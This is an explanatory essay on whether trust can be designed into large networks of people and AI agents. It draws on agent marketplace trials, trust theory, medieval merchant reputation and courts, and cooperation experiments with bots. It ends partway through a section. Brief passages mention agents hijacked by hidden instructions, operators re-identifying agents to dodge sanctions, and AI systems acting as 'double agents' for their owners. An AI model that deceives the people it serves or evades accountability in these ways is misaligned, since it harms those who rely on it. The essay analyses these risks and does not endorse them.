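# Can trust be designed into large networks of people and AI systems?

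## What trust in a network means, and what it takes to design it

Most dealings in a large society are between strangers. Courts, licences, ratings and guarantees exist partly to make such dealings safe enough to attempt, and economists, sociologists and computer scientists have long studied how these institutions work. AI agents are now a new kind of party to these dealings. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, writing code or messaging others, with little step-by-step direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, lists reputation, mediation and contracting mechanisms for AI agents among the institutions it will be important to design.

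A small purchase shows where trust is needed. Suppose Maya wants a second-hand folding bicycle, and Tom, a stranger in another city, has one to sell. Their AI agents negotiate a price of $65, and Maya's agent pays. Similar trades already work among acquaintances. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a market for 69 of its employees, whose agents each had $100 to spend and closed deals without asking them first. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. But the buyers and sellers were colleagues who met afterwards to hand over the goods, while Maya and Tom have no such connection.

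Maya relies on Tom to send the bicycle and on Tom's agent to describe it honestly. She also relies on her own agent. In two trial versions of its market, Anthropic gave some participants a weaker model without telling them. The weaker agents got worse prices. In one case, a weaker agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while a stronger agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

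Tom's reputation is what Maya can learn about his past conduct. A credential is a signed statement about Tom that others can check, for instance that he is who he claims to be. The marketplace acts as a gatekeeper when it lets Tom in or vouches for him. Maya's recourse is what she can do if the bicycle never comes, such as reclaiming the money or suing.

### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust means relying on another party who could act otherwise and whom you cannot fully check or control. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She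 runs little risk, so she needs little trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Staff can predict the behavior of a boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news, but they respond by keeping bad news to themselves.

Trustworthiness means deserving to be relied on, whether or not anyone does so. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (good will towards the particular person who is relying) and integrity (holding to principles that person accepts). Tom, for example, may be honest but know nothing about brakes. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before there is much evidence of benevolence. Their model concerned pairs of people inside organisations, but the same reasoning applies to a network of strangers, where nearly every dealing is an early one. The evidence a designer can offer Maya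 is therefore mostly of ability and integrity.

Maya might also feel safe for a reason that has little to do with Tom's character. If an escrow company holds her money until the bicycle arrives, Tom gains nothing by keeping the bicycle. This is assurance, the expectation that someone will behave well because rules or incentives leave them little reason or opportunity to cheat. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) drew this distinction, treating trust as a bias in how someone reads incomplete information about a partner, and assurance as a perception of the partner's incentives. Assurance seldom removes the need for trust entirely, and in this case Maya has to rely on the escrow company.

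Assurance can also discourage people from dealing with outsiders. Partners in a long-term commitment have little to fear from each other, but they pass up better offers from outside, and the loss grows as those offers improve. Yamagishi and Yamagishi expected such commitments to matter more in Japan than in the United States, and surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans. The Americans were more trusting of people in general and considered reputation more important, while the Japanese considered it more useful to deal through personal relations. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people behave, but Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe also ran two experiments, reported in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*. Uncertainty pushed participants towards fixed partners, and the more trusting participants formed such partnerships less often.

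The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a similar distinction in *AI and Trust* (2025) between interpersonal trust, which relies on a friend's character, and social trust, which relies on strangers behaving predictably. Interpersonal trust is enough when a friend carries a parcel across town, but worldwide delivery requires a service that rests on laws and technology. Much of Schneier's social trust is assurance in the sense above, since laws and security systems compel good behaviour. Reputation is harder to classify. Schneier treats it as interpersonal, yet one of his main examples of social trust, a ride with an Uber driver, depends partly on star ratings. Ratings let strangers use reputation, and several of the hardest design problems arise from this.

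### What happens as a network grows

In network theory, members are nodes and a link between two members is a tie. A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Its clustering is the fraction of pairs among its contacts that are tied to each other. If Maya has four contacts, they form six pairs, and if three of those pairs are tied, her clustering is one half. High clustering helps keep people honest, because someone who cheats Maya will probably meet her friends again, and they will have heard about the cheating.

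A network of n members contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, because each member can pair with n−1 others and each pair should be counted only once. The 69 people in Anthropic's market formed 2,346 pairs, and their 186 deals can have connected at most 8 per cent of those pairs. A million people form about 500 billion pairs. Even if each person had dealt with 150 others, only about one pair in 6,700 would have any history. If each person had ten agents, the agents would form about 50 trillion pairs, a hundred times as many as the people do.

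Maya could ask around instead. If she and everyone else have 150 contacts, she can reach at most 22,350 people through one go-between, and in principle the whole million through two. Clustering lowers both figures because her contacts often know the same people, so the clustered networks that are best for punishing cheats also let her reach the fewest strangers.

Asking around is also limited because trust is only partly transitive, meaning that it doesn't pass fully along a chain as "taller than" does. Maya may trust her friend Ana completely and still doubt Ana's judgement of other people. Mayer and colleagues' point that ability is specific to a domain helps to explain this, since judging character is a different skill from keeping promises. Even good recommendations become less reliable as the chain gets longer. If each of three links were sound nine times out of ten, independently of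 the others, the whole chain would be sound about 73 times in a hundred.

In *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, the economist Avinash Dixit (2003) modelled honesty among traders spread out in geographic, economic or social space. Distant partners offer larger gains, but traders meet their neighbours more often, and news of cheating stays mostly local. Traders therefore stay honest without outside enforcement only when they are close enough to each other. In a small enough world everyone is honest, but as the world grows past that size, the extent of this unenforced honesty is likely to shrink. Costly outside enforcement is useful only in a large world, and even then people may be no better off than in a small self-governing community.

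### What "designed" can mean

A designer who wants Maya to deal with Tom might try to make Tom trustworthy. For people, this happens through upbringing, training and selection. For AI agents, it means shaping and testing a model before deployment, and securing it against hijacking by outsiders, for instance through instructions hidden in a message. Other members of the network usually see only the results of this work.

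Another approach is to make cheating unprofitable without changing Tom. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives the economists' version, in which a well-designed contract makes betrayal cost more than keeping the agreement but doesn't make people more trustworthy. Cheating becomes unprofitable once the gain is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. If Tom stands to gain $65 and would be caught one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $650.

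When an AI agent breaks the rules, it is hard to find someone to penalise. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under changing identities, which weakens reputation and makes sanctions harder to enforce. A bad reputation has no effect if it belongs to a copy that the operator has discarded. Törnberg concludes that identifiable people or organisations must be held accountable, backed by records of what their agents did.

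Members can also look trustworthy without being so. Tom could create a hundred false identities to praise his bicycles, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Misplaced trust can also arise without fraud. Schneier expects people to treat AI systems as friends because they converse fluently and confidently, although they may be "double agents" that also serve the companies that own them. A rise in the number of people willing to deal with strangers or agents is therefore poor evidence that a design works. The design has to lead people to rely on honest members and not on dishonest ones.

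### Personal networks or institutions

Forecasters disagree about how much of this machinery people will need once capable AI is cheap. The American essayist Jordan Hall expects networks of personal trust to displace much of it. In *The Great Transition*, he argues that big organisations dominated the twentieth century because they could afford specialists, because investors found one large firm cheaper to assess than ten thousand small ones, and because an improvement made in one branch spread to all the others. He argues that AI gives small operators the same advantages, so the remaining advantage is the old one of local businesses, whose customers know the owner and will tell others. Hall calls this kind of trust *pistis*, Greek for faith. A companion essay, quoted in the forum thread *Jordan Hall & The Great Transition*, describes it as the only mechanism that allows coordination to scale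 without central control.

Hall wants churches to anchor such networks because their members already share norms and know one another as whole people. In the essay's example, a 25-year-old church member needs $10,000 to expand a window-washing business. Eighteen months of automatically kept records show steady growth, and an investor's AI agent spots the match. The congregation adds what it knows about the applicant, and the investor commits the money with a click.

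Part of this view is widely shared. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also holds that AI is collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating with them and enforcing agreements, but describes agents that deal constantly with institutions. Scale is a problem for Hall's argument, because the essay imagines a network of 230 million people, nearly all of them strangers to each other. A distant investor would rely on business records, which act as a reputation system, and on the word of a congregation, which acts as a gatekeeper. Church elders would watch for defectors. These look like institutions, though unfamiliar ones. A critic in the forum thread objects that they exclude people without the right skills or the right religious community.

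In *The Great Transition… or the Great Integration?*, the British technology blogger Wayne Horkan uses the history of the internet to argue against Hall, pointing out that the early web was open to anyone but search still became concentrated around Google and commerce around Amazon. Horkan expects trust signals to become infrastructure and infrastructure to centralise, but allows that open models and decentralised identity systems might slow this down. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, welcome institutions outright. They argue that correcting AI systems through human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child and cannot scale to billions of agents, which will need digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. A courtroom works because "judge" and "attorney" are defined roles, whoever fills them, whereas Hall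 would rather know the person.

Much of this may depend on cost. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, a later paper by Dixit, describes how small trading networks police themselves well, but each added member makes monitoring and communication more expensive, until formal law becomes more efficient despite its fixed cost. In an invented example, self-policing costs one cent for every possible pair of members, while a court system costs $1 million plus $1 per member. Self-policing is then cheaper up to about 14,000 members. If AI cuts the cost of self-policing tenfold and court costs don't change, the limit rises to about 46,000. If AI cuts all these costs tenfold, the limit stays at about 14,000. Hall's forecast therefore depends on AI helping personal networks more than it helps courts, registries and auditors, and the essay doesn't show that it will.

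Peter Leeson's *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* offers a better argument for Hall's side. It accepts that group punishment breaks down in large and varied populations, but uses a model to show how strangers can still trade widely without outside enforcement if they first send signals that reduce the social distance between them. Leeson draws on trade between groups in precolonial Africa. Maya can learn something from such a signal only if a cheat would find it too hard or too expensive to send. An AI agent can produce many of the signals that people use, such as fluent speech, local knowledge or a long and friendly correspondence, with almost no effort.

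### Four questions to ask of any network

Törnberg builds on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can sustain cooperation through rules on membership, monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. We can compare very different networks by asking four questions on similar topics.

A network might let anyone join, or a gatekeeper might require a fee, a sponsor or proof of identity. If new identities are easy to create, an expelled cheat can rejoin the same day under another one, and a single attacker can easily pose as many members, which is called a Sybil attack.

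One design question is what others can learn about a member's past conduct. Maya needs a record that really belongs to Tom, that he could not have written himself, and that covers the kind of dealing she has in mind. For an AI agent, she would also want to know whether the underlying model has changed since the agent earned its good reputation.

The consequences for a member who commits a breach can include lost trade, expulsion, forfeited money and legal liability. They depend on whether the injured party has any recourse, and on whether the agent, its principal or the company that built the model bears them.

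Whoever admits members, keeps the records or judges disputes can be careless, mistaken or corrupt, so they need oversight too. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems with different mandates should monitor one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm. But Törnberg points out that agents that are separate in name may share an underlying model and its errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

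## Medieval merchants: reputation, exclusion and courts

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean, from Spain to Constantinople, faced a version of Maya's problem. Historians call them the Maghribis because they came from the Maghreb, the Muslim lands west of Egypt. A Maghribi merchant could avoid a long voyage by having an agent abroad sell his goods, but he could not watch the agent at work, just as Maya cannot watch her software. *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2008) gives the example of a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) whose agent in Palermo could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

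Most of the evidence comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with these traders, most of them letters between merchants and agents.

### Greif's coalition

The economic historian Avner Greif proposed that reputation kept the agents honest. His *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) describes the Maghribis as a "coalition" whose merchants hired only fellow members and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. A cheat also lost protection in his own business, because other members could cheat him without being considered cheats themselves. Shared origins showed who was a member, and business letters spread word of who had cheated.

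Some of the letters describe this kind of punishment. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling money from a Maghribi elder. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) recounts his complaint that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into partnership with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg found that he had little success in rebuilding his network even after he cleared his name, so exclusion was hard to reverse.

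After a merchant in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā of keeping the proceeds of a sale, his debtors in Tunisia withheld money from him. A trader's capital thus worked like a deposit that he could lose by cheating. This would make merchants safer to hire as agents, and Greif found that 71 per cent of the Maghribis who appear repeatedly in the documents worked as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 per cent of traders in twelfth-century Genoa.

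### When honesty pays

Suppose an agent earns g in each period of honest work and G in a period when he cheats. Let δ (delta) be the weight he gives to the next period, so if δ = 0.9, a coin next period is worth nine-tenths of a coin to him now. Let q be the chance that news of the cheating ends his trade.

Cheating brings him an extra G − g today. If the news gets out, he loses g in every later period, and those losses are worth δg + δ²g + δ³g and so on, which adds up to δg/(1−δ). Because this happens only with probability q, honesty pays if

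qδg/(1−δ) ≥ G − g.

With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, his future trade is worth 9. If news of cheating always gets out (q = 1), he stays honest for any G up to 10. If it gets out one time in ten (q = 0.1), his expected loss from cheating is only 0.9, and he cheats if G is above 1.9.

How much an agent values the future also matters. An agent with δ = 0.5, perhaps because he means to leave the trade, will cheat for anything above 2 even if everyone is certain to hear of it. One Maghribi merchant, Abraham ben Saadya, sent his brother to Fustat with a large quantity of goods, and the brother became an alchemist's student there. Abraham eventually asked a Jewish court to help him regain control of the goods. Greif observes that the brother saw his future in alchemy and was carrying a very large sum, so he had much to gain and little trade to lose.

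The condition assumes that other merchants will shun a cheat, although refusing to hire a capable agent could cost them money. In the model in Greif's *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), they have a selfish reason to shun him. If nobody else will hire a known cheat, he has less to lose by cheating again, so an employer has to pay him more to keep him honest.

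In an invented example, let G = 5 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that one job in five ends each period for outside reasons, such as a merchant's bankruptcy. An honest agent who loses his job finds another at once, so pay of g per period is worth 10g to him in total. He stays honest if he earns at least 0.5 per period. A known cheat cannot find another job, so he weights the next period's pay by only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the same pay is worth about 3.6g to him. He stays honest only if he earns at least 1.4 per period. A merchant will therefore prefer the honest agent unless the cheat's work is worth over 0.9 more per period.

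This reasoning works only if merchants expect one another to refuse to hire a cheat. If they expect the merchants he didn't cheat to keep hiring him, he has as much to lose as any other agent and costs no more to employ. Greif argues that the Maghribis expected one another to refuse, while the Genoese expected others to keep hiring him.

These expectations also discourage members from hiring outsiders, who have no standing in the group to lose. Greif uses this to explain why the Maghribis had no agents among the Jewish traders of Italy, even though they considered trade with the Christian world highly profitable. Yamagishi and Yamagishi described the same drawback of secure partnerships, which lead people to pass up better offers from outside.

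### Why a larger network weakens the threat

A larger network tends to lower q because a warning reaches a smaller share of the people a cheat might deal with next. Suppose a cheated merchant can warn 150 others. If the cheat has 150 possible partners, the warning reaches all of them. If he has 1,500, it reaches one in ten, and he loses a tenth of his future trade. In the formula, this is equivalent to q = 0.1, and the largest temptation at which honesty is still the better choice falls from 10 to 1.9.

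Growth can also help. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) point out that a reputation system may work only if it covers enough traders and trades, because a member who rarely deals with any one person may still deal often with the group. But if q fell tenfold, future trade would have to be worth ten times as much to compensate.

Greif stresses that merchants need only be able and willing to find out about an agent before hiring him, so not every member has to hear every story. In a small group, finding out might take one letter, but in a large one a merchant would have to discover whom the agent had worked for and then find those people, and he might decide it was not worth the trouble.

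### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom and colleagues designed a model to show how a central record could solve this problem. Their inspiration was the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, where merchants from across Europe traded cloth, wool and spices in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants often brought only samples and promised to deliver the rest later, which let them cheat and never return.

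The model makes reputation as difficult as possible. No two traders ever meet twice, and none can see what a partner did before. Without an institution, every trader cheats at every opportunity. Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge, whom they call the law merchant, and each deal goes through six steps:

1. Before dealing, each trader may pay the judge a fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
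2. The two trade, and each chooses whether to be honest.
3. A victim may complain to the judge at a cost, C, but only if he paid for a query first.
4. If the complaint is sound, the judge awards him damages, J.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay, since nobody can force him.
6. The judge permanently records any award that remains unpaid.

Traders deal honestly with each other only if both have checked the other's record and neither has an unpaid judgment. Checking protects the whole community, but only the trader who checks bears the cost, so he would be tempted to skip it. In the model, he checks because he would otherwise lose his right to complain, and his partner would cheat him. A victim might not bother to report a loss he can't undo, but the prospect of damages gives him a reason to.

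For all this to work, the damages have to fall within a certain range. Set the profit from honest trade at 1, and let f(J) be what it costs the cheat to pay J. This can be more than J, for instance if he has to sell land in a hurry. The condition is

(1−Q)δ/(1−δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[G−1, f(C)].

The left-hand side is the value of the cheat's future trade after fees. If paying costs more than that, he will abandon the trade and keep the money. The right-hand side requires that paying cost him at least what he gained by cheating, and that the damages cover the victim's cost of complaining.

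One of the paper's examples only just meets the condition. The fee takes a third of honest profits, a complaint costs 3, and half of any assets are lost in the transfer. Cheating brings in 7, which is 6 more than honest trade. With δ = 0.9, future trade is worth 6 to the cheat, so he gives up 6 to settle. Of that, 3 reaches the victim and covers the cost of the complaint. The judge can therefore keep traders honest when cheating brings in up to 7, even if they are strangers who never meet again. The limit would be 10 with free and perfect news, and only 1.9 with word of mouth at q = 0.1.

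The record can be very simple because the judge reports only whether a merchant has left an award unpaid. A merchant with a clean record may have cheated several people and compensated them all. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that controlling entry to the real fairs served the same purpose as the queries, since merchants in bad standing couldn't get in. Modern rating sites also keep central records, though they rely mainly on customers' reports.

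### The judge's own temptation

A judge with this much power over reputations could demand bribes. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless he pays. In their solution, traders expect anyone who pays once to face the same demand every time. A trader who pays can then expect no profit from future trade, so he might as well cheat and leave. He does better to refuse and miss one deal, in which case the judge loses a fee and gains nothing.

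Refusal is the better choice if G ≤ 1 + (1−Q)(2δ−1)/(1−δ). With the fee and δ from the example above, the judge's temptation lowers the limit on G slightly, from 7 to about 6.3. The result also requires each trader to keep returning to the same judge, even though the traders never meet each other again, because the prospect of further demands stops a trader from paying the first.

A judge can also take bribes from real cheats. Milgrom and colleagues considered this the hardest kind of bribery to prevent and did not solve it. A trader who can hide an unpaid judgment can cheat again for a profit of G − Q and offer the judge a share. Both gain, and the victim doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about. The model also has only one trading centre, so it doesn't explain how a judge in one town would learn of cheating in another.

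### Who enforced contracts in Champagne

In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011), the Cambridge economists Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie object that the fairs had no private judges. They describe four levels of courts under the counts of Champagne, alongside town and church courts. The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had treated as private judges, were the counts' officials. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people.

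Merchants could often choose among these courts, which gave each court a reason to treat them fairly. Court fees were the towns' only regular income. A priory that had jurisdiction over one fair for a week was popular for its quick judgments and low fees, and usually sat until midnight on the last day. Merchants could also appeal the wardens' decisions. In 1306 a Genoese merchant took a case to the Parlement de Paris, the French crown's high court, after the wardens dismissed his claim.

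The counts had a financial reason to treat merchants fairly because the fairs brought them large revenues. When a nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France, writing that such injuries would ruin his fairs. But nobody could hold later rulers to the same policy. The French crown took over Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the treasury. The crown then barred those Flemish merchants whom the confiscation had left unable to pay their debts.

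Annual revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310. The timing supports Edwards and Ogilvie, who blame royal policy for the decline, although the conflict would probably have hurt trade even without the confiscations. Courts, appeals and competition had restrained the wardens but couldn't protect merchants from the ruler on whom the system depended.

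### The dispute over the Maghribis

Edwards and Ogilvie also reject Greif's account of a coalition. In their 2008 paper they argue that the Maghribis drew up formal partnerships and used Jewish courts and Muslim judges, and they cite Gil's account of Muslim authorities sending soldiers to make debtors pay. The published version, *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2011), accepts that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates who helped to enforce agreements. But it argues that this network was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded, and that the traders combined reputation with law much as European merchants did.

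Greif replied in 2012 that he had always acknowledged the Maghribis' use of courts. In his view, the disagreement is about whether a court could stop a distant agent from cheating. By his count, the sources his critics cite contain at most four court disputes between Maghribi merchants and their agents. A collection of 745 documents has at most six court papers from trade disputes of any kind. By contrast, 13 cases concern the estates of agents who died abroad, and the law required those cases to go to court.

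These low numbers don't settle whether courts kept agents honest, because, as Greif notes, a court that agents feared would also hear few cases. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that Muslim court records were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif answers that many documents in Arabic script did, and that the merchants' letters would have mentioned lawsuits.

The weakness of the Jewish courts is stronger evidence for Greif. They awarded no damages, charged no interest on late payments, and had no independent way of checking an agent's report. Yahūda ben Mūsā formed a partnership in about 1075 with a man who then avoided him and sent neither accounts nor money. Yahūda sued only in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat.

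Greif counts 6 to 10 Muslim agents and partners in his critics' references, which come from documents that name at least 550 Maghribi ones. The group was therefore mostly closed to Muslims in practice, though possibly for reasons other than fear of cheating.

The two accounts are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. Both include reputation and courts, and they differ mainly over how much each contributed and how closed the group was. The merchant who accused Yaḥyā used both the court and reputation. He appealed to the court in Fustat several times, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about Yaḥyā's conduct unless the court resolved the matter. Letters like this show that traders outside a quarrel sometimes punished the accused, but they can't show how often the fear of such punishment kept an agent honest.

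### What remains if the critics are right

If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, economists can't use the Champagne fairs as proof that long-distance trade flourishes without a state. The Maghribis, too, would be an example of reputation working alongside law. But the conditions for honesty are the same either way, because they describe what a cheat stands to lose, and exclusion from the market harms him equally whether a private judge or a count's official imposes it.

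Edwards and Ogilvie find no sign that, before about 1260, the wardens of the Champagne fairs enforced merchants' contracts by banning a debtor's compatriots. A debtor who had left Champagne could escape the courts by staying away for good, but he would lose access to the most important market in Europe. They suggest that this loss, together with effective courts at the fairs, may explain why most merchants paid. The courts could therefore influence merchants even outside Champagne, because those who wanted to return would face them again.

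If a court catches a cheat with probability p and makes him pay F, the earlier condition for honesty to be at least as profitable as cheating becomes qδg/(1−δ) + pF ≥ G − g. Suppose g = 1, δ = 0.9, q = 0.1 and the temptation G is 5. The reputation term is then 0.9 and the total must be at least 4, so pF must be at least 3.1. If the court catches half of all cheats, F must be at least 6.2. With perfect news (q = 1), the reputation term would be 9 and no court would be needed.

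Both versions rest on the assumption that a cheat can't return under another name. A Maghribi would have struggled to do so because his name, birthplace and relatives identified him. If an AI agent's operator can give it a new identity at little expense, and others trade with that identity as readily as with the old one, the operator loses only what it spends on the new identity when the agent is excluded.

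## Experiments that put programs into human networks

Experimenters can test how much the threat of exclusion matters by giving one group of people more chance to drop bad partners than another and comparing the results. Nobody can rerun eleventh-century trade to make that comparison. Experimenters can also add bots, which are computer programs that take part as members of the network, to control exactly how part of it behaves.

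Most of these experiments use a game played for small sums of money. In each round, a player who cooperates pays some money so that others gain more than the player pays. A player who defects pays nothing and still collects whatever the others provide. The group earns most if everyone cooperates, but each player earns more in any single round by defecting. Cooperation usually starts fairly high and then declines.

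### When a network's shape protects cooperators

Theorists had a reason to think that the pattern of ties could prevent this decline without any judge or reputation. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, modelled a population whose members have k ties each, and the ties never change. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour, and every neighbour gains b. A defector pays nothing. From time to time a random member dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves, with better odds for those who have earned more. Among people, the copy can stand for a newcomer who takes up a successful neighbour's habits. Natural selection favours cooperation in this model if

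b/c > k.

The rule works because neighbours copy one another, so cooperators cluster and receive more of one another's help. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among them than the defector. That extra neighbour adds b to the cooperator's payoff. The cooperator also loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its payoff exceeds the defector's by b − ck. If c = 1 and b = 5, the cooperator is ahead by 1 with four neighbours and behind by 1 with six.

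"Favours" here means only that a lone cooperator in a population of N has a better than 1/N chance of eventually converting everyone. In a population of 100, that may be only slightly more than one in a hundred. The result also assumes that the game has a small effect on who gets copied, and it depends on how the copying works. If members compare their own earnings with their neighbours' before deciding whether to imitate, the threshold rises to k + 2. If successful members reproduce first and then replace a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation.

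For someone with 150 contacts, a favour would have to help the recipient over 150 times as much as it burdens the giver. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that the real threshold may be much lower because few of a person's ties are strong. Even so, the rule implies that adding ties makes cooperation harder without enforcement.

### What people did on fixed networks

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether a network's shape affects how much people cooperate. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put them in networks of 24. Every player had five neighbours, but the five networks ranged from four separate groups in which everyone was connected to everyone else (clustering of 1.00) to a random network (0.09). In each of ten rounds, players received points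 and chose how many to contribute to a pool shared with their neighbours. Contributions fell in a similar way in all five networks, with no statistically significant differences between them.

To find out why, Suri and Watts replaced four players with programs that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People gave more next to a generous program and less next to a selfish one, so they were conditional cooperators. Ties among a program's neighbours made their contributions more alike, but clustering spread bad behaviour as readily as good. Generosity did not spread beyond the programs' neighbours, and people two steps away from the generous programs gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games. People with two generous neighbours gave less than those with one, perhaps because they were tempted to take advantage of so much generosity.

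The theory didn't predict cooperation in these networks, so this result doesn't contradict it. Rand, Nowak and colleagues calculate in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014) that the game had an effective benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2.67, well below the five ties (k) that each player had. They ran their own experiment online with 1,163 people arranged in rings, setting both b/c and k at 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation stabilized in the second half of the game where b/c was greater than k, and kept falling where it wasn't. It also fell when the experimenters reshuffled everyone's position each round, even with b/c above k, so lasting ties mattered as well as payoffs.

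Two earlier experiments had met the condition and still found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that one ran each network only once and that the other didn't tell players how the payoffs worked. These objections are reasonable, though they were raised after the results were known. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (2021) concludes that whether networks support or inhibit cooperation depends on how people revise their behaviour.

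### Bots that offered a change of partners

In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) let players leave a bad partner, as real traders usually can, and used bots to influence that choice. Their experiments involved 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each condition.

Each person began with $1.00 and about four human neighbours. In every round, a cooperator paid $0.05 per neighbour and each neighbour received $0.10. Players had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't punish one defector without hurting the rest. The game lasted 30 rounds, but the players didn't know when it would end. After each round, the software picked 5 per cent of all pairs of people. One member of each pair saw whether the other had just cooperated and could then make or break the tie between them.

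In most conditions, every person also had a tie to one bot. Some bots always cooperated. Others played tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying their neighbour's last move. Neither kind materially changed the decline in cooperation. The remaining bots always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour one extra chance per round to change a tie with another person, which the neighbour could refuse. Some of these bots picked the other person at random, some offered an introduction to someone who had just cooperated, and some offered the chance to drop someone who had just defected.

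| What the bots did | Cooperating in the first round | Cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered changes at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Offered introductions to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered the chance to drop defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The groups with the best result happened to start with the lowest rate, so part of their rise may be a return to normal. But they finished well above the average starting rate across conditions, which was 68.2 per cent, and 43 percentage points above the groups without bots.

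It is perhaps more surprising that introducing people to good partners failed. The bots offered these introductions to defectors as well as cooperators. A defector who accepted gained another person to exploit, and the cooperator couldn't refuse, because one player could create a tie alone. Cooperators gathered together and gradually came to earn more than defectors only in the groups where bots helped people drop defectors.

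### Why changing partners alters the prediction

In this game b/c was 2, and people had about five ties each, including the bot, so the fixed-network rule predicts that cooperation will decay. A cooperator with five neighbours paid $0.25 a round and needed at least three of them to cooperate to come out ahead, while a defector could collect from the same neighbours without paying anything.

The rule assumes that a defector keeps those neighbours. As *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) points out, members of a fixed network can change their strategy but not their ties. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (2011), Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found that cooperation failed when players could rarely change their ties. When they could change them often, they left defectors and sought out cooperators, and cooperation stayed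 high.

In Shirado and Christakis's design, the bots gave cooperators many more chances to carry out this threat. Without bots, the software picked a given pair in one of every 20 rounds and gave the choice to either member with equal probability, so a cooperator could drop a particular defecting neighbour in only one of every 40 rounds, on average. When a bot offered to cut one such tie every round, a cooperator with two defecting neighbours could drop a given one in about half the rounds, if the bot chose between them at random. In the formula for the merchants, this is like raising q, the chance that cheating ends a trader's future business.

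A program can also raise cooperation without isolating defectors. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) used simulations to train a program that recommends which ties to make or break. In 13 groups of people who received its recommendations, cooperation averaged 77.7 per cent at the end, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose ties never changed. The program's recommendations moved defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods.

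This seems to contradict the failure of the introductions, but neighbourhood size may explain the difference. Shirado and Christakis found that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had more neighbours overall. An introduction increases both numbers. In a small neighbourhood of cooperators, a defector is surrounded by cooperation but has few people to exploit.

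### A single bot, and bots in plain sight

Giving every person a bot is a heavy intervention, so Shirado and Christakis also tried a single bot with five ties in each of eight new groups. If a neighbour defected, the bot cut that tie and connected to someone who had cooperated. If a neighbour cooperated, the bot offered them the chance to drop one of their other neighbours who had defected or, if none had, to meet another cooperator.

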